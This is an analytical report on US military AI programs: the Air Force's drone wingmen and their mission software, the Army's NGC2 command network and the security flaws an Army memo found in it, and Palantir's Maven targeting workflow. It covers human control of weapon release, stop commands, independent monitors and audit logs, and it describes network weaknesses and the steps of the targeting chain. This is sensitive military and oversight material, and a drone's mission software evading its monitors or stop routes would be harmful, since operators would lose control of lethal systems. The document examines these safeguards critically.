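The price is classified. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said only that the service was meeting or beating its goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or less than about $30 million per aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. At that price, 150 aircraft would cost up to about $4.5 billion. The contracts cover the first three production batches, and Helfrich didn't say how the Air Force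 would divide them between the companies.

### Six software companies, three with funding

Reports of the June awards differed on how many companies were competing to supply the mission software. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, counted "six other companies", while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* counted "three other firms".

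The Air Force's announcement explains both numbers. Six companies are in a six-year contract pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, also won money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. Both reports use the word "other" incorrectly, because Anduril and General Atomics build the aircraft and also belong to the pool. Of the three funded software competitors, only Anduril also builds one of the aircraft.

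The first phase should end around mid-December 2026. The Air Force will then evaluate progress and make a second round of awards. It plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can license software from any of the six companies throughout the contract, so one that loses in 2027 could return later with a better product.

The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that matches operators' needs and feedback. This gives it more power over a supplier after delivery than an ordinary fixed-price licence would. But the announcement doesn't list safety among the conditions for payment. If pilots dislike a program that often stops to ask for confirmation, a supplier could earn more by removing some of those requests. Scoring the software separately on correct refusals and successful stop commands would reduce that risk.

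Anduril also has to help its rival Shield AI. Its engineers spent several months working with Shield AI to put the Hivemind software on the YFQ-44A, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). If Hivemind then performed badly, each company could blame the other's product, and the Air Force would need records from both to settle the dispute.

### A government-owned connection

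Each wingman has flight software, which moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable, and mission software, which determines where the aircraft goes and what it does there. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, is a common design for the connection between them. It lets engineers replace Hivemind with Lattice without rebuilding the aircraft.

The government owns the A-GRA design, and all six software suppliers must comply with it continuously. If Anduril instead owned the connection between the software and its aircraft, it could hinder any rival that wanted to put software on them. The Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026, along with a related standard for mission equipment. Smith (2026) reported in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that both standards separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems.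 Air Force slides call for "strong isolation" between the two so that aircraft can receive rapid software updates.

By February 2026, Collins and Shield AI had begun flight testing their software through A-GRA, Collins on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. General Atomics's YFQ-42A flew for four hours with Collins's Sidekick program in a test that also involved crewed fighters, according to Calibre Defence's *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*.

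The YFQ-44A switched between Hivemind and Lattice during one flight and completed a range of combat tasks with both, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026). The companies announced the flight on 26 February. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind completed every test point, meaning every action the engineers had planned to check. This is good evidence that the connection works in the air, but it doesn't show how either program behaves when a sensor fails or an enemy jams the radio.

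Officials' claims about the speed of replacement also need care. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government page, says engineers can move mission software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". An official told Military Embedded Systems that replacing an operator's control screen once took four months and now takes under five hours. But that result came from a laboratory, and it measures only the time needed to connect a product. Testing whether a new targeting program makes dangerous mistakes could still take months.

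### When Hivemind requests a turn

Suppose an F-22 pilot sends a drone wingman to meet an aircraft approaching from the north. Hivemind plans a route and sends the flight software a command for a hard left turn. The flight software moves the control surfaces to turn the drone. The published division of work supports the sequence up to this point.

The flight software probably checks a requested turn against limits on speed, altitude and wing load before flying it. If the turn would overstress a wing carrying a missile, the software could refuse or fly a gentler turn. This is an inference from the separation in A-GRA and from ordinary flight-control practice, because the Air Force's announcements don't list the requests that flight software may refuse.

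Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. A simple, thoroughly tested program monitors one that is too complicated to test thoroughly, and takes over when the aircraft approaches a limit. F-16s have a system that briefly takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The independent monitors that the Lieber Institute described for Hivemind follow a similar idea, but its essay doesn't show how they work on the YFQ-44A.

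The flight software also needs to report what it did. If it flew a wider turn than Hivemind had requested, and Hivemind continued as if the aircraft had made the requested turn, Hivemind could miscalculate the distance to the next aircraft in the formation.

Even a perfect check of this kind would only keep the aircraft within its limits on speed and load. A smooth turn towards an airliner could stay within those limits. To prevent such a turn, someone would have to give the aircraft a forbidden area or a separate rule about civilian traffic, and test that Hivemind couldn't override it.

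The connection between the programs is a good place to keep an audit log. A record of every request and response would help investigators tell whether Hivemind sent a dangerous request or the aircraft responded wrongly to a sensible one. Because the government owns A-GRA, it could require the same record from every supplier.

An operator's stop command also needs a route to the flight software that bypasses the mission software. Otherwise a frozen copy of Hivemind could block the command meant to stop it. The published separation of the two programs makes such a route possible but doesn't prove that the wingmen have one.

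### If the radio link fails

An uncrewed aircraft that loses contact with its operator has to keep flying, and it needs instructions for doing so. Merlin Labs, an aviation software company, is helping to write the part of A-GRA that covers detecting faults, recovering from failures and adapting to changed missions, according to Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy*. The article describes an effort to standardise emergency behaviour but doesn't specify what a wingman does when its link fails.

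Most large drones that lose contact with their operators follow a plan loaded before take-off. The aircraft might circle while it tries to restore contact, then return along a set route and land. The wingmen probably have similar plans for test flights. In combat, a predictable route home could lead an enemy to the base, so the Air Force might want the mission software to choose another route or continue with part of the task.

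A lost link is a harder problem when weapons are involved. Suppose a pilot approves an attack and the link fails before the wingman reaches its launch point. At 250 metres a second, the wingman travels 15 kilometres in the next minute, and a friendly aircraft may have moved close to the target by then. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon would still allow the attack, because the operator had already selected the target. A contract could set a stricter rule by making approval expire after a few seconds without contact.

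### Approval to fly and the April crash

The Air Force approves its own aircraft, so the wingmen don't need a design certificate from the civilian aviation regulator. Military airworthiness means that a particular version of an aircraft can safely take off, fly and land within approved limits. Engineers choose suitable criteria from a Pentagon handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The programme then has to show with analyses, inspections and test results that the aircraft meets those criteria.

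A senior engineer called the technical airworthiness authority oversees this process. A prototype can fly under a military flight release, which may limit its speed or restrict it to certain airspace. A finished design can receive a military type certificate once it meets the agreed criteria.

The drones carry no pilot, so the danger is mainly to people on the ground and in other aircraft. Engineers might therefore accept more risk over an empty desert than over a town or beside an F-22. They also have to consider the control station and the radio link. These are the Air Force's general rules, and there is no public information on how strictly engineers applied each one to the two wingmen.

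Weapon and mission tests, not airworthiness approval, have to show that Hivemind can distinguish an enemy fighter from a friendly one. The isolation in A-GRA is meant to let engineers assess airworthiness separately from mission performance, so that they don't have to re-examine the whole aircraft after a mission software update. But they would still need to review any update that could change the range of manoeuvres sent to the flight software.

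The flight software failed in the programme's first crash. At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Nobody was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss. A joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

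An autopilot uses those figures to calculate how sharply the aircraft will respond when a control surface moves. If the figures are wrong, the autopilot may move the surface too much or too little. The company's president, David Alexander, said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the error came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for the prototype.

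General Atomics corrected the software, and the YFQ-42A resumed flying on 20 May after a pause of about six weeks. The company said that "technical authorities", which it did not name, had endorsed the changes. These authorities probably included the Air Force's airworthiness engineers, since a prototype needs their approval to fly.

Separating the two kinds of software can protect the autopilot from a fault in Hivemind but, as the crash showed, can't correct the autopilot's own mistakes. To correct those, the aircraft would need an independent check, such as a second estimate of its weight or a comparison between its expected and actual movement. A correct weight at take-off is not enough, because the weight changes as the aircraft burns fuel and releases missiles.

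### Who may release a weapon

The Air Force gave its clearest public statement on weapon release when it announced the first missile shot. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the service said that the wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons", that only a human operator may decide to release one, and that the operator stays in control of the aircraft "at all times".

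General Dale White, who manages critical weapons programmes for the Pentagon, used different language in the same announcement, saying the tests showed that the aircraft "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The statements are compatible if an operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the aircraft then moves into position and times the launch. They conflict if "pilot-defined parameters" means a pilot can mark out an area and tell the wingman to attack any enemy aircraft it finds there. That would make the wingman an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and it would probably need senior review. White's words could have either meaning.

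Anduril's account of the shot supports the narrower interpretation. Mark Shushnar, its vice president for autonomous airpower, said that Lattice received a target track (a running estimate of an object's position and movement), an operator told the YFQ-44A to engage that target, and the aircraft fired as instructed (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*).

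An official photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026) is dated 10 July, the day of the flight. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert and the target existed only in software. The Air Force had first flown the aircraft with an inert missile to check its handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and missile in a simulated environment.

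The shot provided evidence that the YFQ-44A could follow a firing command and release a missile, but not that the missile would hit a moving aircraft or that Lattice would block an attack on a friendly one. Other countries had already run tests with more realistic targets. In December 2025, a Turkish drone fired at a physical target aircraft, and an Australian MQ-28 successfully engaged one in a test with Boeing.

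General Atomics' aircraft, now called Vengeance, fired its first AIM-120 later in the year, also at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the missile came from an internal weapons bay, whereas the YFQ-44A had carried its missile under a wing.

The promise of human control "at all times" comes from a press release, so it doesn't show what the contracts require. It is also hard to apply literally to an aircraft whose radio may fail. The Air Force could make the promise testable by specifying who may give the firing order, how long the order remains valid, and how quickly the aircraft must respond to a cancellation. The AIM-120 missile guides itself with its own radar at the end of its flight, so the operator's main chance to prevent a mistaken attack comes before launch.

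### Formation flights and crewed fighters

In October 2026 the Air Force demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). This brought testing closer to the intended use, in which a fighter pilot directs a drone wingman while flying another aircraft.

Hivemind then directed several wingmen in formation. The flight took place on 26 October and Shield AI announced it in November, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

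Formation flying is a demanding test because each aircraft must account for the others' movements. If one wingman receives old position data, it may turn into space another has already entered. The October flight is evidence that Hivemind can coordinate several aircraft under the conditions tested. But the announcement came from a company competing for the main software contract, so the Air Force's own measurements would be stronger evidence.

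Both aircraft are due to join Emerald Flag in Florida, their first large exercise with crewed fighters (Καραϊωσηφίδης, *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF*, 4 December 2026). An exercise of that size could reveal problems that don't appear in a planned flight, such as conflicting orders from two pilots or a radio network with too many users.

### Production before the tests were complete

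The Air Force ordered production before several of the tests most relevant to combat. Neither aircraft had fired a missile by 17 June. The F-22 demonstration and Hivemind's formation flight came about four months later. In February, Anduril had listed weapons integration, flights with several aircraft and work with crewed fighters as the next stage of testing.

The June contracts also combine production with engineering and manufacturing development, the phase in which a programme normally finishes and tests its design. This overlap can save time, but a fault found late may force the Air Force to modify aircraft it has already bought. GAO has criticised the same practice in the F-35 programme for years.

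In its June announcement, the Air Force said that the two designs "meet rigorous mission requirements" and were ready for full-scale manufacturing. The announcement didn't include the requirements or the results. Before the award, an Air Force experimental unit had used the YFQ-44A to test ways of operating and deploying wingmen, and that exercise continued in the week of the April crash.

In May, after the YFQ-42A returned to flight, Helfrich had said that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). He meant that the Air Force would rather take chances during development than leave pilots to face an enemy without the new aircraft. The crash supports part of his argument, because it revealed a serious fault without injuring anyone, and the other company's aircraft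 kept flying.

But accepting more risk in development reduces risk in war only if testers find the faults before the aircraft reach combat units. A software error may be cheap to correct on 150 aircraft, but a weak wing or a badly placed antenna could be expensive to fix. Small first batches would limit the cost, but the Air Force hasn't disclosed how large the first batches are.

Independent test results would help settle the question. The test director's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025, which ended before the YFQ-44A's first flight and all the missile shots. The cuts to the director's staff are a general reason for concern, but they are not evidence of a fault in either wingman.

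American law has long barred major weapons programmes from moving beyond low-rate production until they finish initial operational testing. The Air Force's phrase "full-scale manufacturing" doesn't show that the service has moved beyond that stage, because the first three batches may still count as low-rate production.

The Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it expects to choose their primary mission software, which makes the operational tests harder to plan. If testers evaluate the FQ-44 with Lattice and the Air Force then chooses Hivemind, the engine and airframe results will still be useful, but testers will need to repeat the tests of targeting, teamwork and operator control.

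## The Army's battlefield command network

The US Army is building a command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), around Anduril's Lattice software. The Army wants it to give a general, a supply officer and a howitzer crew the same current information and to carry orders between them. In September 2025 an Army security official warned that an early version let every user see everything and kept no record of what users did. About a year later the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the network to more units.

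### One network for many jobs

The Army has long run artillery, supply and airspace on separate systems, so an officer who wants to shell a target may have to check another system for friendly aircraft in the way. NGC2 brings the data together. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Soldiers carry tablets that show friendly troops, vehicles and buildings, and commanders use the same data to plan and give orders. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers:

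- Transport: the radios, satellite links and other connections that move information.
- Infrastructure: the computers and storage, some in the cloud and some able to work without it.
- Data: the common source that the applications draw on.
- Applications: the programs that soldiers and commanders use.

An error in the data layer can spread widely. If the layer places a friendly platoon a kilometre from its true position, the artillery program and the commander's map will both use the wrong position.

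In March 2025 a battalion and its higher headquarters tried an early version of the network in an exercise. That July the Army gave Anduril's team a $99.6 million, 11-month other transaction agreement to build a prototype for the whole 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. The Army described this as a continuation of an existing agreement. Design Development Today's *Anduril Awarded $99.6M for U.S. Army Next Generation Command and Control Prototype* names Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies such as Striveworks and Govini among the partners. According to GAO, Anduril qualified for this type of agreement by certifying itself as a nontraditional contractor.

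The Army made a second agreement with Lockheed Martin, whose team built a parallel version for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The Army rated both prototypes as low in technical risk, though a network that is easy to build can still be vulnerable to intrusion. GAO reports that the Army saw Anduril's work as more of what the company had already done, with more vehicles.

### What the Army's security official found

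Before software runs on a military network, a responsible official normally has to grant it an authority to operate. Engineers document the system's protections, assessors check them, and the official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official can also attach conditions, such as a deadline for repairs. For the NGC2 prototype, the official was Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer.

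Chiulli signed a memo on 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced the agreement. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the memo describes "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Chiulli also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The published passages don't show whether the prototype had full authority to operate at the time or only permission for limited tests.

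Reuters also saw the memo. Its report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, describes three main flaws.

The first problem was that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or job. A disloyal soldier, or an enemy patrol that captured a supply clerk's logged-in tablet, could have looked up classified information from every other part of the division. Proper access controls would have limited the clerk's account to supply information, such as how much fuel a battalion had.

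The usual protection is to give each person only the access the job requires. Each time the clerk requests something, the software checks the clerk's identity, clearance and role, and it refuses requests for artillery targets. These checks depend on a reliable way to identify users. Katie Arrington, then a senior Pentagon technology official, told Congress in 2025 that all the department's systems had to connect to an approved identity service by the last quarter of fiscal 2026. That deadline was still about a year away when Chiulli signed the memo, but the rule that people may see classified information only if they have clearance and need it was already decades old.

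The second flaw was that the system did not log what users did. An intruder could have copied a plan, or an insider could have browsed files for weeks, and nobody could have traced it afterwards. Normally a system records each action with the time and the account, and stores the record where users can't edit it. Security staff or software can then watch for odd patterns, such as a clerk downloading artillery plans at 3 a.m.

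The third was that the platform hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessing. Such counts often include false alarms and faults that no attacker could use, so the 200 figure is better evidence of unfinished work than of danger. But a single exploitable flaw, even in a weather application, could let an enemy read whatever data that application can reach.

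To prevent this, a buyer reviews an application's code before admitting it and checks that each update comes from the supplier. It also confines the application to the data it needs, which limits what an intruder could reach.

Each flaw made the others more dangerous. An attacker could enter through a weak application, move freely because the platform had few internal limits, and remain there because the platform kept no record of users' actions. Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access".

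### An order to fire with no record

The Army has also used NGC2 for artillery missions. On 30 September 2025, less than four weeks after the memo, Anduril reported that soldiers at Fort Carson had fired 26 live howitzer missions using the network's artillery program. They worked beside crews with older equipment, and the company said NGC2 users fired "in seconds" while the other crews struggled with delays. Reports of the exercise don't mention whether the network was logging users' actions by then.

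Suppose a battery shells a farmhouse and kills a family. The gun crew can tell investigators which coordinates it received, but not where they came from. An officer may have typed a wrong digit, a program may have changed the figures while converting them between formats, someone else may have used the officer's account, or an intruder may have moved the target. Depending on the cause, the Army would respond with retraining, a software repair, a prosecution or a search for the intruder, but without a log it would have little basis for choosing. It might punish an officer for a software fault, or excuse a careless officer who blamed the software.

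Investigators can't recreate the missing record. The officer's screen changes every few seconds as new reports arrive, and the data in the system the next morning won't show what the officer saw at 14:03. Witnesses and any recordings of radio traffic can help, but there is less talk to record when orders are sent digitally.

Open access makes the inquiry even harder. If everyone can open the artillery program, investigators have to consider every user instead of starting with, say, 12 accounts. A user who can open the program can't necessarily send a fire mission through it, and the published parts of the memo don't show whether ordinary users could do both.

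This kind of audit would need more than a list of logins. As with a wrong interception, investigators would need the source data, a record of what the screen showed and the time of approval. The log should also record the software version and any attempt to cancel, so that investigators can tell whether an override failed or nobody tried one. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't require any of this for NGC2, since soldiers choose the targets and fire the guns. The requirement would have to come from security rules or from the Army's agreement with Anduril.

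### The replies and the evidence of repairs

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the Army had used the assessment to help the programme office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). The article's title goes further than Garciga's words, because an office can mitigate a flaw without removing it from the code, for example by cutting a weak application off from classified data. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, Particle.news' summary of other outlets' reporting, Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and one application still needed work.

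Anduril said engineers had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development and called the memo "an outdated snapshot". A Palantir spokesperson said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform".

The Army and Anduril have a reasonable case, because prototypes have faults and an assessment in the seventh week is supposed to find them while they are easy to correct. But Chiulli also criticized the process that had let in unreviewed software, and that process could introduce new faults after engineers fixed the old ones. Access limits and logs are also basic protections that designers normally include from the start.

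Palantir's reply and the memo could both be true, because Palantir's code could have had no known vulnerabilities while the assembled network still let every user open everything. The company advertises audit logs and access controls, but they help a customer only if someone configures them and the other companies' applications use them too.

Most public evidence of repairs comes from officials and mainly concerns outside applications. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control purchases, told reporters in summer 2026 that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network. Army leaders said they had excluded vendors that couldn't meet the security requirements. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the network's defences during the previous year's tests.

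Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division gave the most specific account. He told Axios that monitoring tools had detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had got in. If his account is accurate, the network had gained a useful protection against the third flaw, but quarantine could also disable a tool in the middle of a fight. An artillery unit whose program is quarantined needs another way to receive orders, especially an order to stop.

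There is much less evidence on the other two flaws. Software that monitors applications doesn't necessarily record what each soldier looked at or approved. According to GAO, the Army requires a repository open to "credentialed users" and services that help manage security and access. Credentials alone wouldn't fix the problem, because the users in Chiulli's memo were already authorised.

GAO's report, published in August 2026, doesn't discuss the memo. It cites the Army's test command, which evaluated an exercise in January and February 2026 and deferred a review of system vulnerabilities to future events. That doesn't contradict Garciga, because the security office could have checked the repairs separately. But no published test shows that a clerk can no longer open the artillery data, or that investigators could trace a fire order from the first sighting to the gun.

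### From one battery to a division

The 4th Infantry Division developed the prototype through a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. The first linked a single sensor to a decision or a weapon, according to Anduril (2026). By the fourth, early in 2026, soldiers were trying more than 50 uses, some with the Marine Corps, and they again fired howitzers through the network. The company says the fifth tripled the size of the data mesh, the linked computers that share the information.

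The Army's test command reported progress with AI applications and with sharing data among allies during the exercise it evaluated. It called the communications resilient and effective, though the exercise had not stressed them to their full capacity. This was an important gap because an order to cease fire is most likely to arrive late under heavy traffic and jamming.

The Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026 was a harder test. Anduril ran the network across the division with more than 160 field computers, over 2,500 devices and 40 applications (Ceder 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*). The troops also worked through simulated cyber and electronic attacks. Neither the Army nor Anduril has published how many attacks succeeded, how long the defenders took to notice them, or how many messages failed to arrive.

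In July about 10,000 people took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) is the best independent account, because its reporter spent four days there and spoke to dozens of soldiers. Troops liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but said that connections failed fairly often and that some applications didn't show all the data they needed. They also said that equipment overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

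A lost connection can be dangerous even when the screen still looks normal. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels five kilometres in ten minutes, so if its icon stopped updating ten minutes ago, the crew could be far from the position shown and driving towards someone else's target. A display can reduce this risk by showing how old each position is. Some soldiers at the exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. Whiteboard maps also go out of date, but soldiers are unlikely to mistake them for a live feed.

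The division also had to balance security against ease of use in combat. Earlier tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. The commanders insisted that the vendors change this, so a soldier now logs in once and further checks run in the background. The change was probably necessary, since people find ways around a login they can't use. But it makes a captured tablet more useful to an enemy, and the background checks and access limits have to compensate for that.

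The Army said after the exercise that NGC2 had shortened the time from finding a target to attacking it, but gave no figures (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The 26 live artillery missions that Anduril reported in 2025 are of limited help, because even if all of them had gone perfectly, the calculation used earlier for clean trials would still allow a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. Anduril did not publish the firing times or accuracy of the two groups of crews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faster crews were as careful.

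### The choice of Anduril

The Army made its main choice of supplier on 22 June 2026, before the desert exercise, when it put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both divisions. The layer has Lattice and Palantir's Foundry at its core, with further data tools from the company Raft. The Army ordered the work under its $20 billion contract with Anduril and gave no price. Lockheed remained the lead company for the 25th Infantry Division but must now help install Anduril's layer there. The Army aimed to have both divisions on the common layer by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*.

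The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) attributes the decision to ten months of feedback and data from the two divisions' exercises. It doesn't compare the two versions or include any security results. A common layer helps safety because the Army can fix a fault once and send the fix to everyone, and investigators can work with one log format, but one bad update could also affect every division.

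Anduril says no single company should control every part of the network. The Army can replace individual applications and radios fairly easily, but all the applications rely on the common data layer, which deepens the Army's dependence on Lattice.

### The $1.8 billion contract

On 29 July, as the desert exercise ended, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale". Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had told senators in May that the biggest risk was moving too slowly, and that he wanted the network in every division within two or three years instead of five, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). His argument is serious because soldiers who keep the old systems may lose to an enemy who finds and attacks targets faster, but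 it doesn't show that a particular version of the network is safe enough to field.

As the expansion began in September, III Armored Corps in Texas started receiving only two of the network's four layers, transport and infrastructure, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). I Corps, which commands forces across the Pacific, was to get all four, starting with software in October.

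Anduril's new contract, dated 30 September and announced by the company on 5 October, pays for that work. It commits $162.8 million, about 9 per cent of the $1.8 billion maximum, to a first period, and the Army can add the rest through options over five years. I Corps will be a harder test than Colorado, because its units may be thousands of miles apart with unreliable links between them. An Army spokesperson had nothing to add to the company's announcement (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

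No public account of the contract mentions a security or test condition, though the contract itself may contain some. The contract options would be a good place for them. The Army could refuse to extend the network to another division until testers had tried to open restricted data from an ordinary account and reconstructed a practice fire mission from the logs alone.

A general Army rule may also have applied. A U.S. Army (2025) policy memo requires programmes whose cybersecurity strategy needs approval from the Army's or the Pentagon's chief information officer to obtain an endorsement at least 30 days before events such as a contract award. For this contract, the deadline would have been 31 August. No public record shows whether NGC2 needed or received the endorsement. An endorsed strategy would still only be a plan for security, so the Army would also have to test the network.

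GAO objected that the Army had a tentative goal of expanding the network to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no schedule showing which units would receive it each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The 4th Infantry Division's version alone cost more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps and upkeep. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce both the schedule and the estimate. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the commander responsible for fielding the network said in October that the timing depended on resources. If money runs short, testing and new equipment will compete for funding.

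The number of outside applications is growing. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army chose nine companies in October to build more of them for $93.6 million over one year. On 23 October the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a service that lets companies submit code for automated security checks before they bid for work. Getting an authority to operate often takes months. Chiulli, now the Army's acting chief information officer, presented the project and wants companies to be able to log in and get a "green check mark" within minutes.

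An Army official said the project would make the process more accessible without lowering the security requirements (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Quick checks suit one flaw in Chiulli's memo, the unassessed applications, because a scanner can find many known weaknesses in code and a company can correct them early. They are less useful against open access and missing logs, which depend on how the Army connects and configures the applications. Testers have to look for those faults on the assembled network, using real accounts and roles.

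## Palantir's Maven targeting software and the TITAN ground station

In the Army's command network, soldiers choose the targets and the software transmits their orders. Palantir's Maven Smart System is used earlier in the process, to search images and intelligence reports for possible targets, show them to analysts, and suggest which aircraft or launcher to use. American forces relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran. According to press reports, Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to a missile strike that killed at least 123 children at a school. But because Maven doesn't fire weapons itself, the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons may not cover it.

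"Maven" can refer to Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 that includes AI models for recognising objects in images, or to the Maven Smart System, the software in which staff see the models' results and act on them. Most people now use the name for the software.

### From a yellow box to a strike order

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked beside a road. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of what happens next, using Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Together they give roughly this sequence:

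| Stage | What Maven does | What the person sees | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Runs AI models on video and satellite images | A box around the launcher, with a label | Accepts or rejects the label |
| Nomination | Moves the detection into a targeting workflow | The launcher as a possible target | Selects it for further work |
| Checking | Brings together other data about the place | Images and records from connected sources | Identifies the object, confirms that it is a lawful target and sets its priority |
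| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and launchers | Options with time to strike, distance and fuel | Picks one |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A request to strike | Approves or refuses it |
| Attack | Passes on the order, then shows the result | The order, and later images of the damage | Fires, then assesses the damage |

Maven's map marks possible targets with yellow boxes and shows friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, according to 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A launcher may be one of thousands of objects on the map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources.

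Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the middle of the sequence in March 2026. He moved a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click", then opened a screen for generating courses of action, according to the transcript in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. Staff used to do this work on eight or nine systems and move detections between them by hand.

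The demonstration showed a person acting at each of these steps, but not whether Maven requires one. If an administrator gave one account permission for several stages, a single officer could accept the label, choose the missile and send the order. The buyer could require different people for the checking and approval stages. Maven could probably enforce this, since Probasco reports that it can restrict data and change the screen according to a user's role or clearance.

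An override is simple before launch because a request should not proceed unless someone approves it. Maven's approval steps no longer help once the missile is launched, and stopping the attack then depends on the missile and its radio link.

Maven also uses large language models, which a former technology chief for the program has described as taking in thousands of detections, finding patterns over time and helping analysts develop courses of action. An analyst who reads a model's summary sees less of the original evidence than one who looks at the image. These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until the dispute over permitted uses, after which officials planned to move all classified work to other models by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Any earlier tests of the tools would need repeating with the new models.

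### TITAN

The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, does a similar job from a truck. It uses AI to turn images and intercepted signals from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors into target recommendations for long-range weapons. Analysts work in the truck or a nearby vehicle, so they can move with the force.

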